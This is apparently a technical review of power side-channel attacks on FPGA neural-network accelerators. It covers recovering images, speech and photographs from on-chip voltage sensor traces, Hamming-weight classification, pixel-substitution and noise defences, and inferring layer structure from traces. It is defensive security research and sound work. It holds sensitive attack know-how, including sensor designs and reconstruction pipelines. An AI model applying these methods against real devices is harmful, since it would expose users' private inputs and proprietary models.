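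The training examples come from a profiling device, the attacker's own board with a copy of the victim's accelerator. Wei and colleagues' power template also required profiling, but it could only look up stored readings that resembled the new ones. A trained network can combine information from the whole trace and handle traces unlike any in its training set, but it needs far more examples. Wei and colleagues profiled with 300 images, while the Karlsruhe training set had 60,000.

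### How Power2Picture turns a trace into an image

Lukas Huegle and colleagues published the image attack, Power2Picture, in 2023, and co-author Meyers includes it in the 2026 thesis. It targets a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network for recognizing handwritten digits. This version calculates with low-precision integers and uses 4 bits for each value passed between layers, so the attack shows that images can be recovered even when the weights are not binary.

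On the main board, a PYNQ-Z1, the accelerator runs at 50 MHz and five TDCs run at 100 MHz, so each TDC gives two readings per accelerator clock cycle. The researchers averaged the readings from the five sensors. They used signals from the accelerator to start and stop the recording. A real attacker would not have these signals, but could use the visible voltage drop at the start of an inference as a trigger.

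The generator, the network that produces the images, comes from a standard programming example for generative adversarial networks, in which one network turns random noise into images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Huegle and colleagues kept only the first network, gave it traces instead of noise, and trained it to reproduce the image that the accelerator had been processing.

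The generator's first two layers reduce the trace to 128 numbers. A third layer expands these into 12,544 values, enough for 256 grids of 7 by 7. Three transposed convolution layers, which spread each value over a patch of a new grid, then enlarge the picture to 14 by 14 pixels and then to 28 by 28.

During training, a loss function measures how far the generated image G is from the original O, and the training procedure adjusts the generator's weights to reduce it:

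loss = MSE(G, O) + MSE(∂G/∂x, ∂O/∂x) + MSE(∂G/∂y, ∂O/∂y)

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term compares the pixels themselves. The other two compare the differences between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically. Huegle and colleagues found that these extra terms significantly improved the images. A made-up row of six pixels shows why:

| Row | Pixel values | Error in the pixels | Error in the differences |
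|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 200, 200, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too bright throughout | 50, 50, 250, 250, 50, 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Too little contrast | 50, 50, 150, 150, 50, 50 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

Both imperfect rows have the same pixel error, but one keeps the edges of the stroke intact and the other halves their contrast. The extra terms penalize only the row with halved contrast.

Once the generator is trained, the attacker records one trace per image from the victim and passes it through the generator. Because one trace is enough, Power2Picture also threatens images that the victim processes only once, whereas the thresholding attack needed about 200 runs before a digit became recognizable.

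### Results on digits and clothes

Huegle and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothes, from the same two collections that Moini and colleagues used. Their main measure is recognition accuracy, the share of recovered images that a classifier assigns to the right category. The accelerator works on a reduced-precision copy of each image, so they trained one generator to reproduce that copy and another the full-precision original. The SSIM values in the table are for the generator trained to reproduce the original.

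| Test | Originals recognized | Recovered, reduced-precision training | Recovered, full-precision training | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 0.62 |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1, 0 °C | 98.7% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 0.59 |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 0.57 |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1, victim with different weights | 98.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 0.57 |
| Clothes, PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | 88.0% | 53.0% | 65.0% | 0.38 |
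| Digits, ZCU104, separate victim board | 98.9% | 55.1% | 49.8% | 0.49 |
| Digits, ZCU104, same board as profiling | 98.9% | 73.0% | 67.2% | 0.60 |

The best digit result is higher than the 89.8% that Wei and colleagues reached with an oscilloscope and a power template, even though it came from on-chip sensors and a victim that is harder to read. The two studies used different test sets and classifiers, so their results are only roughly comparable.

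Clothes were much harder to recover. The classifier recognised pullovers 39 percentage points less often in the recovered images than in the originals, mostly because it mistook them for shirts or coats. It also classified about 20% more of the trousers as dresses, which could happen if the gap between the legs disappeared. Recognition of bags and ankle boots, which have more distinctive shapes, fell by only 11 points each. The attack apparently recovers the general shape of a garment better than the details that separate similar garments. Full-precision training also helped here, probably because shades of grey matter more for clothes than for digits.

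### Different boards, weights and temperatures

An attacker cannot profile on the victim's own chip, so Huegle and colleagues used two PYNQ-Z1 boards. They trained the generator on traces from one board in an ordinary office and kept the other, the victim's, in a shielded climate chamber. They also recompiled the design for the victim's board. Recompiling changes the placement and wiring of the circuits, which can alter the traces even though the accelerator computes the same thing.

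The attack still recovered over 94% of the digits recognizably at every temperature, including 70 °C, far above the temperature during profiling. Retraining the victim from a different random starting point, which gives it different weights, lowered the result to about 93%. An attacker who knows the architecture therefore does not need the trained weights to build a useful generator. However, Huegle and colleagues changed only the starting weights, not the architecture or the type of images.

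The larger ZCU104 gave much weaker results. The classifier recognized 73% of the digits when the researchers profiled and attacked the same board with the same compiled design, and 55% when the victim was a separate board with a recompiled design. Because the board and the compilation changed together, it is unclear which caused the drop. There is no same-board result for the PYNQ-Z1, but its high accuracy suggests that any such drop was small. The researchers suspect that the ZCU104 did worse overall because its sensor readings vary over a much narrower range.

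Wu and colleagues (2025) convert power traces into three-dimensional surfaces, from which a neural network recovers the input. Meyers mentions the method in one sentence, without giving its accuracy or saying whether the sensor was on the chip, so this mention cannot count as evidence for a remote attack.

### From images to speech

Sound is harder to recover than a digit image because even one second of it contains far more data. In *Talking Traces*, Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori (2026) attacked accelerators that recognize single spoken words. They used Google's Speech Commands collection of 105,829 one-second recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers.

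The researchers attacked two victim networks that take sound in different forms. One takes a waveform, which lists the sound's amplitude at regular intervals. Each recording lasts one second and has 8,000 values. The other takes a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency band over time. Each spectrogram has 80 bands and 81 time steps, or 6,480 values, compared with 784 pixels in a digit image. Both the bands and the strengths use logarithmic scales, which suit speech.

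A spectrogram leaves out the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. To play a recovered spectrogram as sound, the attacker must estimate the phase. The Griffin-Lim algorithm does this approximately, so the sound loses some quality even if the spectrogram is perfect.

FINN generated both accelerators, which ran at 50 MHz, while four sensors ran at 100 MHz. The researchers chose FINN's default setting, which streams the weights from separate memory during inference. Streaming hides some of the leakage, but using the default makes the test more realistic.

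Meyers describes a reconstruction network with two parts. An encoder reduces 20,000 values from the trace to 256 numbers, and a decoder expands these into a spectrogram or a waveform. The encoder uses convolutions, which can detect a pattern even when its position shifts slightly, so the traces do not have to line up perfectly.

The loss for spectrograms has the same three terms as in Power2Picture, plus a fourth that compares the values the original and recovered spectrograms produce in one layer of a separate speech classifier. This rewards the reconstruction network for preserving the features that a classifier uses to tell words apart, even if they make up a small part of the spectrogram.

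### Speech results

The table shows how many of the recovered spectrograms the victim network recognized. The results in the last column also use a diffusion model, a second network that refines the recovered spectrogram. For comparison, the victim network recognizes 92.2% of the original spectrograms, and random guessing among 35 words would be right 2.9% of the time.

| Board | Traces per recording | Without diffusion | With diffusion |
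|---|---|---|---|
| PYNQ-Z2 | 10, averaged | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 1 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| ZCU104 | 10, averaged | 68.9% | 73.8% |
| ZCU104 | 1 | 55.9% | 62.7% |

With the diffusion model, averaging ten runs of the same recording hardly helps on the PYNQ-Z2. It still adds 11 points on the ZCU104, so noise remains a problem on that board. The single-trace networks also had the advantage of ten times as many training examples, because the researchers recorded ten traces of every training clip and used each as a separate example.

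To measure how much the decoder limits the result, the researchers trained an autoencoder that compresses the original spectrogram and rebuilds it with the same decoder design. The classifier recognized 90.1% of the rebuilt spectrograms, so most of the attack's loss in accuracy comes from extracting information from the power trace rather than from generating the spectrogram.

The waveform attack did much worse. The classifier recognized at most 35.8% of the recovered waveforms, compared with 86.1% of the originals. The network reproduced the sound's loudness over time but not its frequencies. The researchers say that a careful listener can still make out many of the words in these waveforms, and that words from the recovered spectrograms are clear, but they report no formal listening test.

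The thesis and Meyers's conference poster, *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, use the same wording to summarize both attacks as single-trace recovery of images and audio with up to 96% recognition accuracy. The 96% figure comes from Power2Picture, which reached 96.4% for handwritten digits on the PYNQ-Z1 at 25 °C. The best single-trace results for speech and clothes are 81.0% and 65.0%, respectively.

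The speech attack has also been tested less under changed conditions. Reibold and colleagues assume the attacker knows the victim's exact network, including its weights. They report no tests with a second board of the same type or with retrained weights, and they list both kinds of mismatch among the practical challenges.

### A sensor made of ordinary wiring

Reibold and colleagues used routing delay sensors instead of TDCs. These sensors send a signal to many flip-flops over separate paths through the chip's general wiring, rather than along a delay chain. The paths differ slightly in length, so the signal has reached only some of the flip-flops when the sensor is read. As in a TDC, the number reached falls when the voltage drops.

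The attacker calibrates the sensor so that the signal arrives at many flip-flops almost exactly when the sensor is read. A tiny change in voltage then switches many of them at once, whereas in a TDC it moves the signal by only a few stages. The design software can also place the flip-flops freely, while a TDC has to fit in one column of the chip.

Because of the placement rule, the TDCs did not fit on the PYNQ-Z2 beside the whole accelerator, so the researchers compared the sensors on a shortened version that ends after the third convolution layer. With single traces, the classifier recognized 70.5% of the spectrograms recovered with routing delay sensors and 60.0% of those recovered with TDCs. With ten averaged traces, the figures were 76.3% and 67.2%. A single trace from the routing delay sensors therefore gave better results than ten averaged traces from the TDCs. The choice of sensor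 explains part of the attack's success, though a TDC might do better or worse against the full accelerator.

### What the diffusion model adds

The researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real spectrograms and having the model predict that noise. To refine a recovered spectrogram, the model starts from a noisy image and removes the noise in many small steps, using the first network's rough version as a guide.

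This improved recognition by 3 to 7 points and sharpened the edges in the spectrograms. The diffusion model receives only the rough spectrogram, not the trace, so it can make the information in the spectrogram easier to recognize but cannot extract more from the voltage readings. Any detail it adds comes from what it learned about speech.

### How much comes from the trace

Every network in these attacks, most obviously the diffusion model, could produce a convincing picture from a trace that contains little information, because it was trained on thousands of typical inputs.

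When several images could have produced the same trace, the output that minimizes the expected squared error in Power2Picture's loss is their average, weighted by how common each image is in the training data. The loss terms for neighbouring pixels do not change this. If the traces contained no information, the ideal generator would always output the average of all training images, which is a grey blur. If the traces revealed only which digit the victim was processing, it would output the average training image of that digit.

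Recognition accuracy alone does not show whether a generator recovered an image or only identified its category. A generator that could identify only the digit from the trace, and produced an average image of that digit, might also score around 96%, because a classifier would probably recognize it. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, while the 784 pixels of an image occupy 6,272 bits.

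Some evidence suggests that Power2Picture recovers more than the digit's category. Huegle and colleagues looked at recovered 4s that the classifier got wrong and found them close to the originals, with small errors in critical places. A generator that had only got the category wrong would have produced a typical 9, for example, instead of a slightly damaged version of that particular 4. However, the researchers judged only a few examples, by eye.

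Other results do not remove the doubt. Huegle and colleagues calculated that their digits differ more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than Wei and colleagues' did, yet a classifier recognizes more of them. They suggest that their larger test set may explain this, but a larger test set would not by itself make digits easier to recognize. A generator that fills in typical strokes would produce both results. SSIM does not settle the question either, because the average 7 also resembles most individual 7s to some degree, and Huegle and colleagues did not measure how much.

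For speech, the timing of the words is good evidence that information comes from the trace. A speaker may say the word early or late in the one-second recording, and a model cannot infer that timing from general knowledge of how the word sounds. Even the poor waveform reconstructions had sounds similar to the original at the right times.

Reibold and colleagues also tested the network on words it had not seen in training. They repeated the training seven times, each time leaving out five of the 35 words, and then tested on all 35. Recognition accuracy averaged 74.42%, but this mostly reflects familiar words, since only five of the 35 were new to the network in each test.

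The accuracy for the new words alone can be estimated if the seven groups covered each word once. With s for familiar words and u for new ones, the average is

74.42 = (6/7)·s + (1/7)·u

If familiar words stayed at the 81.0% of the full experiment, u is about 35%. If they fell to 78% because there was less training data, u would be about 53%. Either way, new words did considerably worse than familiar ones, so the network relies partly on having been trained on a word. But if it could only reproduce familiar words, it would score close to zero on new ones. Some of the 35 words share sounds, such as "go" and "no", which may have helped.

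Recognition accuracy may also overstate the quality of the recovered speech in general. The fourth term of the loss trains the network to do well on a speech classifier, and the victim's classifier, which has a similar design, then scores the output. The recovered sound could contain the features that such classifiers use and still differ from the original in the speaker's voice or tone.

Several simple controls would help to separate the two contributions:

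- Comparing each recovered 7 with other people's 7s as well as with its own original. If the trace reveals only the digit, the recovered image should match them all about equally well.
- Training a generator on traces paired with the wrong images. Its score would show how much it can achieve from knowledge of typical images alone.
- Training on digits and testing on clothes, or training on random patterns, which have no typical shape to learn.
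- Reporting results for left-out words or digits separately from the rest.

Huegle and colleagues report none of these for Power2Picture, and the speech experiment comes close only to the last. Wei and colleagues' mammogram test was an early version of the third, since a template made from digits could not have supplied the outline of a breast. As attackers add more processing after the measurement, it becomes more important to know how much of a recovered picture comes from the side channel. Etim and colleagues, who use a trained model to colour their recovered photographs, measure this separately.

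## Recovering colour photographs from a convolution filter

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an image of a handwritten digit. Etim and colleagues produced the first colour pictures of this size from an on-chip TDC. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories on which researchers train and test image classifiers. One of their two attacks reconstructs the picture, and the other only predicts its category. Both apply trained models only after the attacker has arranged the readings into an image, which makes it easier to check how much the models add.

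### The victim circuit

The researchers built a single filter from the first layer of VGG-19 as the victim, and no other part of the network ran on the chip. That layer has 64 filters, each with one three-by-three kernel for red, one for green and one for blue. Unlike the binarized networks, the filter has fractional weights, so it multiplies each pixel by a 32-bit number. Its output has 222 by 222 values, because the kernel cannot be centred on the pixels at the edge.

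The filter ran at 25 MHz on a PYNQ-Z2 board, beside a TDC sensor running at 50 MHz. The filter was slow enough for the sensor to take about 42 readings per output value, whereas Moini and colleagues had one reading per pixel in each run. The sensor's buffer filled after 21 milliseconds, about half an image, so the victim had to process every photograph at least twice, and the researchers joined the halves by hand. Moving the readings to a computer took about 33 minutes per photograph. A faster connection would solve this problem, but with their equipment the researchers tested only five photographs in the visual attack and nine in the classification attack.

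They also amplified the signal by making the victim's power use depend more strongly on the Hamming weight of each pixel, but they do not explain how. In their view, this only enlarges an existing signal, and a better sensor or more measurements could replace the amplification.

That is true only if the unmodified circuit leaks the same quantity, which is not certain. The circuit subtracts the image's mean from each pixel before multiplying, which changes the pixel's bits. If the mean is 120, a pixel of 127 enters the multiplier as 7, which has three 1s in binary instead of seven. A pixel of 119 enters as -1, which is all 1s in a 32-bit number. Without amplification, the signal may therefore follow the original pixel's Hamming weight much less closely. Etim and colleagues report no results without amplification, so their experiment does not show whether an attacker could recover images from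 an unmodified filter.

### Separate and combined colour channels

How much the attacker can learn about colour depends on how the accelerator processes the three channels. A small accelerator may send red, green and blue through the same multipliers one after another. An attacker who knows when each channel starts gets a separate trace for each and can combine them into a colour picture.

Faster accelerators, which Etim and colleagues consider more common, process all three channels at once. The attacker then gets a single trace of the total power use. A red pixel (200, 0, 0) and a blue pixel (0, 0, 200) look much the same in this trace, so the recovered picture is greyscale.

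### From trace to photograph

The visual attack assumes that power use follows brightness, so Etim and colleagues treat its results as a best case. The attacker first corrects small timing errors in the trace and reduces the readings to one value per position. The resulting image is 222 by 222 pixels, while the original photographs were up to 2,272 pixels wide, so the attacker enlarges it by interpolation. With an aggregate trace, the attacker also uses a trained model to add colour, either before or after enlarging the image, and the order made little difference.

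The researchers first tried the recovery on simple patterns. The sensor picked up an image split into black and white halves, and a checkerboard with two squares per side. Checkerboards with eight and 16 squares per side came out with obvious errors. Their squares were 28 and 14 pixels wide, much larger than the fine detail in a photograph.

The table gives average scores for the five photographs. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the mean squared error between two images in decibels:

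PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller error. A PSNR of 14.4 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 49 brightness levels out of 255, and 28.25 decibels to an error of 10 levels.

| Picture compared with the original photograph | Mean PSNR | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original shrunk to 222 × 222 and enlarged again, no attack | 28.25 | 0.781 |
| Grey picture from the aggregate trace | 14.25 | 0.417 |
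| The same picture after a model added colour | 14.21 | 0.417 |
| Colour picture from per-channel traces | 14.77 | 0.426 |

The first row is a control for the loss of resolution. Even an attacker with a perfect sensor would recover only 222 by 222 values, so this method could reach a mean SSIM of at most 0.781. The average over all the attacks was 0.420, which is 0.580 below a perfect score of 1. Resizing accounts for 0.219 of that gap, and the remaining 0.361 comes from the measurement and the missing or wrong colours.

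### Recovered and invented colour

The second and third rows show how much the colouring model contributed. For a fair comparison, Etim and colleagues copied the grey picture into all three colour channels, then compared both it and the coloured version with the original colour photograph. The colours, which the model had invented, brought the pictures no closer to the originals on average. Adding them lowered the mean PSNR by 0.04 decibels and left the mean SSIM unchanged to three decimal places. Both scores fell for three of the five photographs.

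A colouring model has to guess even when it receives a perfect grey photograph, so the trace does not cause this problem. Etim and colleagues tried a commercial service, DeepAI, and a free program based on *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016), a method designed to produce plausible colours rather than the true ones. In a test on 10,000 photographs, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 89.5% on a measure of colour accuracy per pixel, while leaving every pixel grey scored 89.1%. Yet people who saw the model's version next to the real photograph mistook it for the real one in 32% of cases, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference.

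Some of the colours the model adds will be right, because it has learned from other photographs that grass is green. But the attacker can't tell which ones are right. If the victim's picture shows a car, the trace may reveal its outline, but the colour of the paint is a guess.

The unchanged SSIM is weak evidence by itself. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that visibly different colours can score about 0.99 when the images are first converted to grey, and advises against using SSIM for colour images. Etim and colleagues avoided the conversion by calculating SSIM on the colour channels, but the index still mainly compares local patterns, which hardly change when a model adds colour. PSNR is more useful here because it compares the colour values directly. *A spatial hue similarity measure for assessment of colourisation* (2020) criticizes such pixel-by-pixel measures for penalizing plausible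 colours that differ from the original. This penalty is a drawback when judging a colouring model, but it is needed to test whether an attacker learned the true colours.

The colours in the per-channel pictures do come from the traces, because the attacker only enlarges these pictures. Etim and colleagues describe the pictures as clearly sharper and closer to the originals, but the scores were only 0.5 decibels and 0.009 higher than for the plain grey picture. For one of the five photographs, the colour picture scored worse than the grey one.

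These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a blank picture, which Etim and colleagues do not report. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 49, which is not unusual, a uniform picture with the same mean also gets a PSNR of about 14.4 decibels. SSIM is better at telling a blank picture from a real one, but it depends heavily on the photograph. The fifth photograph had by far the largest pixel errors, with an average PSNR of 8.94 decibels, but also the highest SSIM, 0.604. It also had the highest SSIM after resizing alone, 0.927, which suggests that it has large smooth areas where a high SSIM is easy to get.

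### Classifying images by their Hamming weights

The second attack assumes that the trace reveals each pixel's Hamming weight, which Etim and colleagues consider more physically realistic. If all 256 pixel values were equally common, a pixel's weight, which has nine possible values, would give about 2.5 of the pixel's 8 bits. A Hamming-weight image also has bright and dark patches where the original is smooth, because similar shades can have very different weights.

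Classifiers trained on normal photographs are not suited to such images, so the researchers trained five new networks. They replaced each pixel value in about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with its Hamming weight multiplied by 31, which spreads the nine possible weights over a range from 0 to 248. For example, a pixel value of 200 is 11001000 in binary, which has three 1s, so it becomes 93.

They then tested the networks on 50,000 other photographs. A program calculated the Hamming weights directly from these photographs, so the test did not involve an FPGA. The table shows how often each network's first guess was correct (its top-1 accuracy) and, for comparison, the accuracy of the same type of network on ordinary photographs. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

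| Type of network | Ordinary photographs | Perfect Hamming-weight images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 63.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| MobileNet V3 | 74.1% | 58.6% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.7% | 59.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Hamming weights evidently preserve most of the information needed for classification, probably because the outlines of objects remain. In one account in the paper, the researchers chose the factor 31 because it gave the best accuracy on a validation set, and in another they fixed it in advance. Even if they tuned it, tuning a single number could not explain results hundreds of times better than chance.

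### Classification from real traces

For the test on the FPGA, the researchers selected nine photographs by contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values. Three had the highest contrast in the collection and were mostly black and white, three were high-contrast colour photographs, and three had the lowest contrast. The researchers classified the recovered images with seven checkpoints (saved versions) of the five networks, including two each of VGG-19 and the Vision Transformer from different stages of training.

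The checkpoints gave 16 correct results out of 42 for the six high-contrast photographs and none out of 21 for the three low-contrast ones. At least one checkpoint recognized each high-contrast photograph, but an attacker would not know which checkpoint was right. ResNeXt-101 did best, recognizing four of the six. ConvNeXt, the best network in the software test, recognized only two.

With 1,000 categories, 16 correct results out of 42 is far more than chance would produce, so the recovered images contained information about what the photographs showed. But the 42 results come from only six recovered images. The two VGG-19 checkpoints gave the same result on all nine photographs, so counting both adds almost no evidence.

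The low-contrast photographs failed before classification, because the recovered images did not resemble the correct Hamming-weight images. The differences in power were probably too small. Black and white pixels have weights of 0 and 8, while the 20 grey values from 100 to 119 have weights between 3 and 6. The successful photographs do little to confirm that the sensor measures Hamming weight, because Hamming weight and brightness are nearly equivalent in a mostly black and white picture.

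### Why the two sets of results do not combine

The software test measured how well a network could classify perfect Hamming weights. The hardware test also depended on how well the sensor could recover the Hamming weights. The software test's 74.2% accuracy therefore describes what an attacker could do with a perfect sensor, and it would be wrong to cite it as the success rate of a power attack.

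The hardware results do not give a success rate for typical photographs either. All nine photographs tested came from the extremes of the contrast range, and most photographs lie in between. The overall figure also depends on the mix of high- and low-contrast pictures. It is 38% for the high-contrast ones alone and 25% for all nine. Multiplying a hardware rate by a software rate would not help, since the hardware results already include the classifier's mistakes.

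Measuring a success rate requires real traces from a large, unselected set of images. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, recorded such a set, but with an electromagnetic probe held against the board instead of an on-chip sensor. They targeted a complete network, generated with FINN, that sorts small colour images into ten categories. They recorded traces for 10,000 images, used 90% of them to train and tune a classifier, and tested it on the rest. The classifier named the right category for 43.8% of the test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Because it learned from the traces, they did not have to assume that the leak follows Hamming weight. The result supports the idea that a complete network leaks the category of a colour image, but does not show that an on-chip sensor could detect the leak.

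### Replacing pixels to hide them

Etim and colleagues also tested a defence in which the victim changes each pixel's Hamming weight before the image reaches the network. A fixed table gives a replacement for each of the 256 pixel values. The replacement must have a different Hamming weight and lie within a budget of 30, 60 or 90 brightness levels. For a pixel value i, the rule picks the value j that maximizes

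|j − i| / |HW(j) − HW(i)|

where HW is the Hamming weight. This ratio is largest when the brightness changes a lot and the Hamming weight changes little, which is the opposite of what the defence needs. With a budget of 30, for example, a pixel of 100 becomes 130. The victim's network receives a pixel that is 30 levels too bright, while its Hamming weight only falls from three to two. Over all 256 values, the rule changes the brightness by 29 levels on average and the Hamming weight by exactly one.

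The researchers measured the effect in software on the same 50,000 photographs. They again gave the attacker's networks perfect Hamming weights, this time calculated from the altered images.

| Type of network | Victim, budget 30 | Attacker, budget 30 | Victim, budget 90 | Attacker, budget 90 | Attacker retrained, budget 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 28.5% | 60.6% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
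| ResNeXt-101 | 55.3% | 65.7% | 5.8% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 | 43.4% | 55.9% | 14.4% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| Vision Transformer | 67.6% | 54.0% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 73.2% | 72.2% | 49.8% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

At the smallest budget, the accuracy of a victim running VGG-19 fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while that of an attacker using the same type of network fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. The other victims lost between 11 and 31 percentage points, and no attacker lost more than about 5. At a budget of 90, the defence made most victims nearly useless, but the attackers still classified about half or more of the images correctly.

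Retraining helped the attackers further. The table of replacements is the same for every image, so an attacker who knows the rule can apply it to the training photographs. After three more passes through this altered training set, all five attackers improved by 2 to 11 points at a budget of 90. At a budget of 30, three improved and two got slightly worse, but there was little accuracy to regain, and an attacker can keep the original network if it works better. The researchers did not retrain the victims' networks on altered images, which might recover some of the loss, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy a well-prepared victim would lose to the defence.

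The defence appeared more successful on real traces, where correct results for the six high-contrast photographs fell from 16 to 6 out of 42. Almost all of the drop came from the three colour photographs, which went from 10 correct results to 1, while the three mostly black-and-white photographs went from 6 to 5. One VGG-19 checkpoint recognized a photograph that it had missed without the defence. These differences are hard to interpret with so few images, and the software test shows that most of the protection disappears if the attacker can read the Hamming weights accurately.

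Etim and colleagues also added artificial shadows to two photographs, using a method developed to fool image classifiers. The attacker's networks still got 5 of 14 results right, perhaps because a shadow adds sharp edges that show up in the trace.

They point out that a better substitution rule would maximize the change in Hamming weight for a small change in brightness. At a budget of 30, such a rule would change the weight by 3.5 levels on average and the brightness by only 15.6. They have not tested it on any network, and the attacker could still retrain against a fixed table of this kind. They suggest choosing the replacements at random for each inference, which would remove the fixed pattern, although an attacker who records many runs of the same image might be able to average out the random changes.

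Another defence disturbs the voltage instead of altering the image. In *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) place ring oscillators on the chip and switch them on and off to draw extra current. They calculate the switching pattern to mislead the kind of model an attacker would use to interpret the trace. Because the victim's input is unchanged, this avoids the loss of accuracy that makes pixel substitution impractical. But Yan and colleagues designed the defence to hide the network's architecture, and they did not test whether it also prevents an attacker from recovering images.

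## Inferring layer types and layer sizes from traces

An attacker who wants the network's architecture instead of its input can ignore the small differences caused by individual pixels and use the shape of the whole trace. Each layer performs the same number of operations for every image, so its duration and pattern depend mainly on its type and size. Averaging traces is also easier than in the image attacks, because the victim doesn't have to process the same image in every run.

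### Why layers look different

A network's designer chooses the type of each layer and its hyperparameters, the settings that determine its size. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues (2021), in *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, relate these settings to the number of multiplications in a layer:

Fully connected layer: N_in · N_out

Convolution layer: W² · F² · D_in · D_out

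N_in and N_out are the numbers of values that enter and leave a fully connected layer. For a convolution, W is the width of the output, F is the width of the kernel, and D_in and D_out are the numbers of input and output channels. Each filter in a layer produces one output channel. The output width follows from the input width:

W = (W_in − F + 2P)/S + 1

Here P is the padding, the number of rows of zeros added at each edge, and S is the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. A pooling layer compares values instead of multiplying them.

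These counts would give the duration directly if the arithmetic units were always busy, but in some layers the units are sometimes idle. A convolution applies each weight at many positions, so the accelerator does a lot of arithmetic for each value it fetches. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image and may spend much of its time waiting for memory. While it waits, fewer signals change at once, so the voltage drops less. The survey *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) attributes the distinctive traces of different layer types to how the layers access data.

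Many traces also repeat a pattern, because a layer is usually too big for the arithmetic circuit to process at once. The accelerator divides the layer into blocks, and for each block it loads data, calculates and stores the results. The voltage drops during the calculation and recovers in between, so the spacing of the peaks depends on the work in each block, and the number of peaks depends on the number of blocks.

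### What a duration reveals about size

An attacker who knows the accelerator's throughput can calculate the number of multiplications in a layer from how long it runs. *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* describes one possible version of the VTA that multiplies a 2 by 16 matrix by a 16 by 16 matrix in every clock cycle, which takes 512 multiplications. If a convolution keeps this circuit busy for 225,792 cycles, or 1.9 milliseconds at 120 MHz, it contains 225,792 × 512 = 115,605,504 multiplications.

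Many layers have this number. With a 3 by 3 kernel and equal numbers of input and output channels, the output width times the number of channels must be 3,584. The layer could be 56 pixels wide with 64 channels, 28 with 128, 14 with 256 or 7 with 512. All four occur in ResNet-18, a published image classifier with 18 layers, so an attacker cannot tell them apart by duration alone.

The attacker can rule out most of these sizes by working through the network in order, because the output of one layer is the input of the next. Suppose the previous layer produced 256 channels of 14 by 14 values. With the usual padding, a stride of 1 keeps the width at 14 and a stride of 2 reduces it to 7. The measured duration then requires these numbers of filters:

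| Kernel | Filters with stride 1 | Filters with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 2,304 | 9,216 |
| 3×3 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 5×5 | 92.2 | 368.6 |
| 7×7 | 47.0 | 188.1 |

A 5 by 5 kernel would need 92.2 filters to match the measured time exactly. A layer must have a whole number of filters, but one with 96 would take only 4% longer than measured, and a 7 by 7 kernel with 48 filters only 2% longer. An attacker whose timing is accurate to within 5% could not exclude either configuration.

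The next layer may not reveal the stride, because a 3 by 3 kernel produces 50,176 values with either stride, and a following convolution with stride 1 would take equally long in both cases. Attackers therefore also rely on design conventions. Horváth and colleagues found that published attacks generally assume square kernels, usually of odd width, and a stride of 1 or 2. Here, the natural guess would be a 3 by 3 kernel with 256 filters and stride 1. Fully connected layers are simpler because an attacker who knows the number of inputs can calculate the number of neurons from the number of multiplications.

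The pattern within a layer's trace can distinguish kernel sizes that require the same number of multiplications. Horváth and colleagues, for example, could tell apart the averaged traces of a 3 by 4 kernel and a 4 by 3 kernel applied to a square image. They used an electromagnetic probe, so an on-chip sensor might miss the difference.

### Cutting a trace into layers with ring oscillators

Zhang and colleagues used these differences to build a complete attack that converts raw readings into a list of layers. The victim ran on a ZedBoard, a small development board with an FPGA and an ARM processor, and processed one layer at a time. The sensor consisted of 20 ring oscillators, whose counts the attacker summed. One oscillator ran continuously, and when its readings showed that a heavy computation had started, the attacker switched on the other 19.

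The researchers collected over 20,000 readings per run and reported a sampling rate of 100 MHz. At that rate, the readings would cover only 0.2 milliseconds. AlexNet, one of the networks they attacked, needs about a billion multiplications, so to finish in that time the accelerator would have to perform roughly 50,000 in every 10-nanosecond cycle. The stored readings must therefore have been much further apart. The attack does not need a reading for every clock cycle, because even a short layer lasts many cycles.

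Before each layer, the FPGA waits while the processor sends the layer's settings and weights to memory. Power use usually falls during this wait, which marks the boundary between layers. The researchers trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to label each reading as "layer" or "boundary". It labeled only 61.83% of readings correctly, because a single reading within a layer can be as low as one at a boundary.

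They then slid a window of 300 readings along the trace and took a majority vote at each position, which raised the accuracy to 96.57%. If the errors had been independent, a vote among 300 readings would almost never have been wrong, so the remaining errors probably come from noise that affects neighbouring readings together and from windows that contain parts of both a layer and a boundary. They treated more than three boundary windows in a row as a boundary, and counted the segments between boundaries to get the number of layers.

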